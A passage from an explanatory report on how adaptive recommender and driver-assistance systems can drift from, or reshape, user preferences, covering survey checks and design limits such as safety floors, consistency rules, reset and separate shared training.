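Asking people questions can reveal a mismatch between what the system infers and what they want, even without a control group. Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when the rules marked a video as a match, users agreed less than half the time. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%. When Meta used that model for ranking in tests with over 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and engagement by 5.2%.

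Meta wanted better matches and wasn't looking for drift. To find drift, a company would have to ask the same people the same question every few months and compare their answers with what it had inferred about them.

| Inferred preference | Stated preference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The person tolerates more, or the system misread them |
| Stays the same | Changes | The system missed a real change |
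| Changes | Changes in the same way | The person's preference has drifted |

The first row fits the passenger who stopped gripping the seat but still wanted 2.0 seconds. The last row fits both Ruth and Sam. It would also fit someone who had grown more confident with age, so the company would still need a comparison group to find the cause.

Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest. Meta weights the answers to correct for this, but that helps only to the extent that the company knows how the two groups differ. Training on the answers will also make the system's inferences match the surveys better, whether or not they match what people want. A company should therefore keep some answers out of training and use them only to check the inferences. KGI's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) also suggests relying on signals that are deliberate or take some effort. For example,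 a rider who opens a menu to set a longer gap probably wants one.

### Limits built into the system

Designers can also restrict what a system learns and how far it can act on it, without waiting for evidence of drift.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | The system learns an unsafe setting from a tolerant person | Less comfort for people who want to go past it | Fixed limits are in use; effect on drift untested |
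| Learning only from consistent interventions | The system learns from slips and one-off events | Slower learning | Proposed |
| Showing what the system learned | People don't notice how it has changed | Attention, and possible influence on their answers | On sale in simple form; effect on drift untested |
| Reset and undo | Mistakes are hard to unlearn | Loss of useful learning | Drivers found unlearning hard; undo itself untested |
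| Separate shared training | Some users' drift becomes everyone's default | Less data for the shared model | Separate settings exist; effect on drift untested |

With a safety floor, the car keeps the learned gap or a set minimum, whichever is longer. In the earlier example of a passenger who never recovered, a floor of 1.5 seconds would stop the gap from shrinking any further. The passenger's tolerance would also settle at 1.5 seconds, because each ride moves it towards the gap they experience. Many passengers could end up at the floor, so the company should choose a gap acceptable for everyone, not the shortest one it could defend in court. The floor also has to rise in rain or on worn tyres.

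A minimum headway reduces road capacity as well as comfort. At a headway of 1.5 seconds, a lane can carry at most 2,400 cars an hour, compared with 3,600 at 1.0 second. Speed limits on the system would also be unpopular with some drivers. Porsche's ordinary function never plans to exceed the legal limit, but the learning version that Schwager and colleagues tested could do so after a driver's interventions. Capping the learning version at the legal limit would block many of the changes Porsche's commuters wanted most.

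A system can also filter the evidence by learning only from consistent interventions. Suppose the software changes its plan for a bend only after the driver has corrected it in the same direction on at least three of the last five drives. If a driver's foot slips at the bend on 2% of drives, the chance that slips alone meet this condition in any five drives is less than one in 10,000. A driver who corrects the speed on 80% of drives meets it 94% of the time, but a driver with a milder preference, who corrects it on 40% of drives, meets it only 32% of the time, so the rule often misses mild preferences as well as filtering out accidents.

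The rule would still learn from a red light the driver meets every morning, unless the software also classified the reason for each intervention. Schwager and colleagues report that neural networks could distinguish voluntary interventions from necessary ones in recorded drives, but haven't yet tested the combined system with drivers. Consistency also doesn't protect against induced shift, since Ruth would ask for 1.0 second every time after fifty rides.

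Showing people what the system has learned would address the Porsche participants' complaint about unexplained speeds, and showing past settings too would reveal drift. But seeing the stored value might influence people's answers, as predicted ratings influenced television viewers. A car could reduce this effect by letting riders try a few unlabelled gaps and pick one before showing them the stored value. Drivers should do this while parked.

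Undo and reset require the company to keep earlier versions of each person's profile. Undo removes one lesson, such as the effect of a slip on the accelerator, in a single step, so the person doesn't have to correct it over several drives. Reset removes everything the system has learned, including what the person liked, which it must then relearn. Neither reverses the system's effects on the person. If Ruth resets her taxi to a 2.0-second gap, she will still find that gap irritating, and the taxi will learn from her reactions and soon return to a shorter one. On X, people who switched off the algorithm still followed the accounts it had led them to. A useful reset would therefore also list the choices people made because of the system's suggestions and offer to reverse them.

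Keeping personal adaptation separate from shared training protects newcomers. In the example with recovery, an experienced rider's car ended up at about 1.4 seconds. If the company used such riders' data to set the default, a new rider who tolerates nothing shorter than 2.0 seconds would get 1.4 on the first trip. Some newcomers would leave, and the data from the rest would make the default look popular. The company could instead learn the default only from people's first few rides. If riders take 50 trips on average and the company uses only the first five, it gives up 90% of its data on comfort, though it could still use every trip to teach the cars to recognize cyclists.

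In federated learning, people's devices do part of the learning and send the company changes to a model instead of the underlying data. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial of a federated recommender that let users switch between standard and more varied recommendations. Participants changed their settings 248 times and gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.93 out of 5. People will evidently use such controls, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether their preferences drifted. Keeping data on the devices doesn't keep drift out of the shared model either. If thousands of riders have got used to a short gap, the changes from their devices will shorten everyone's default.
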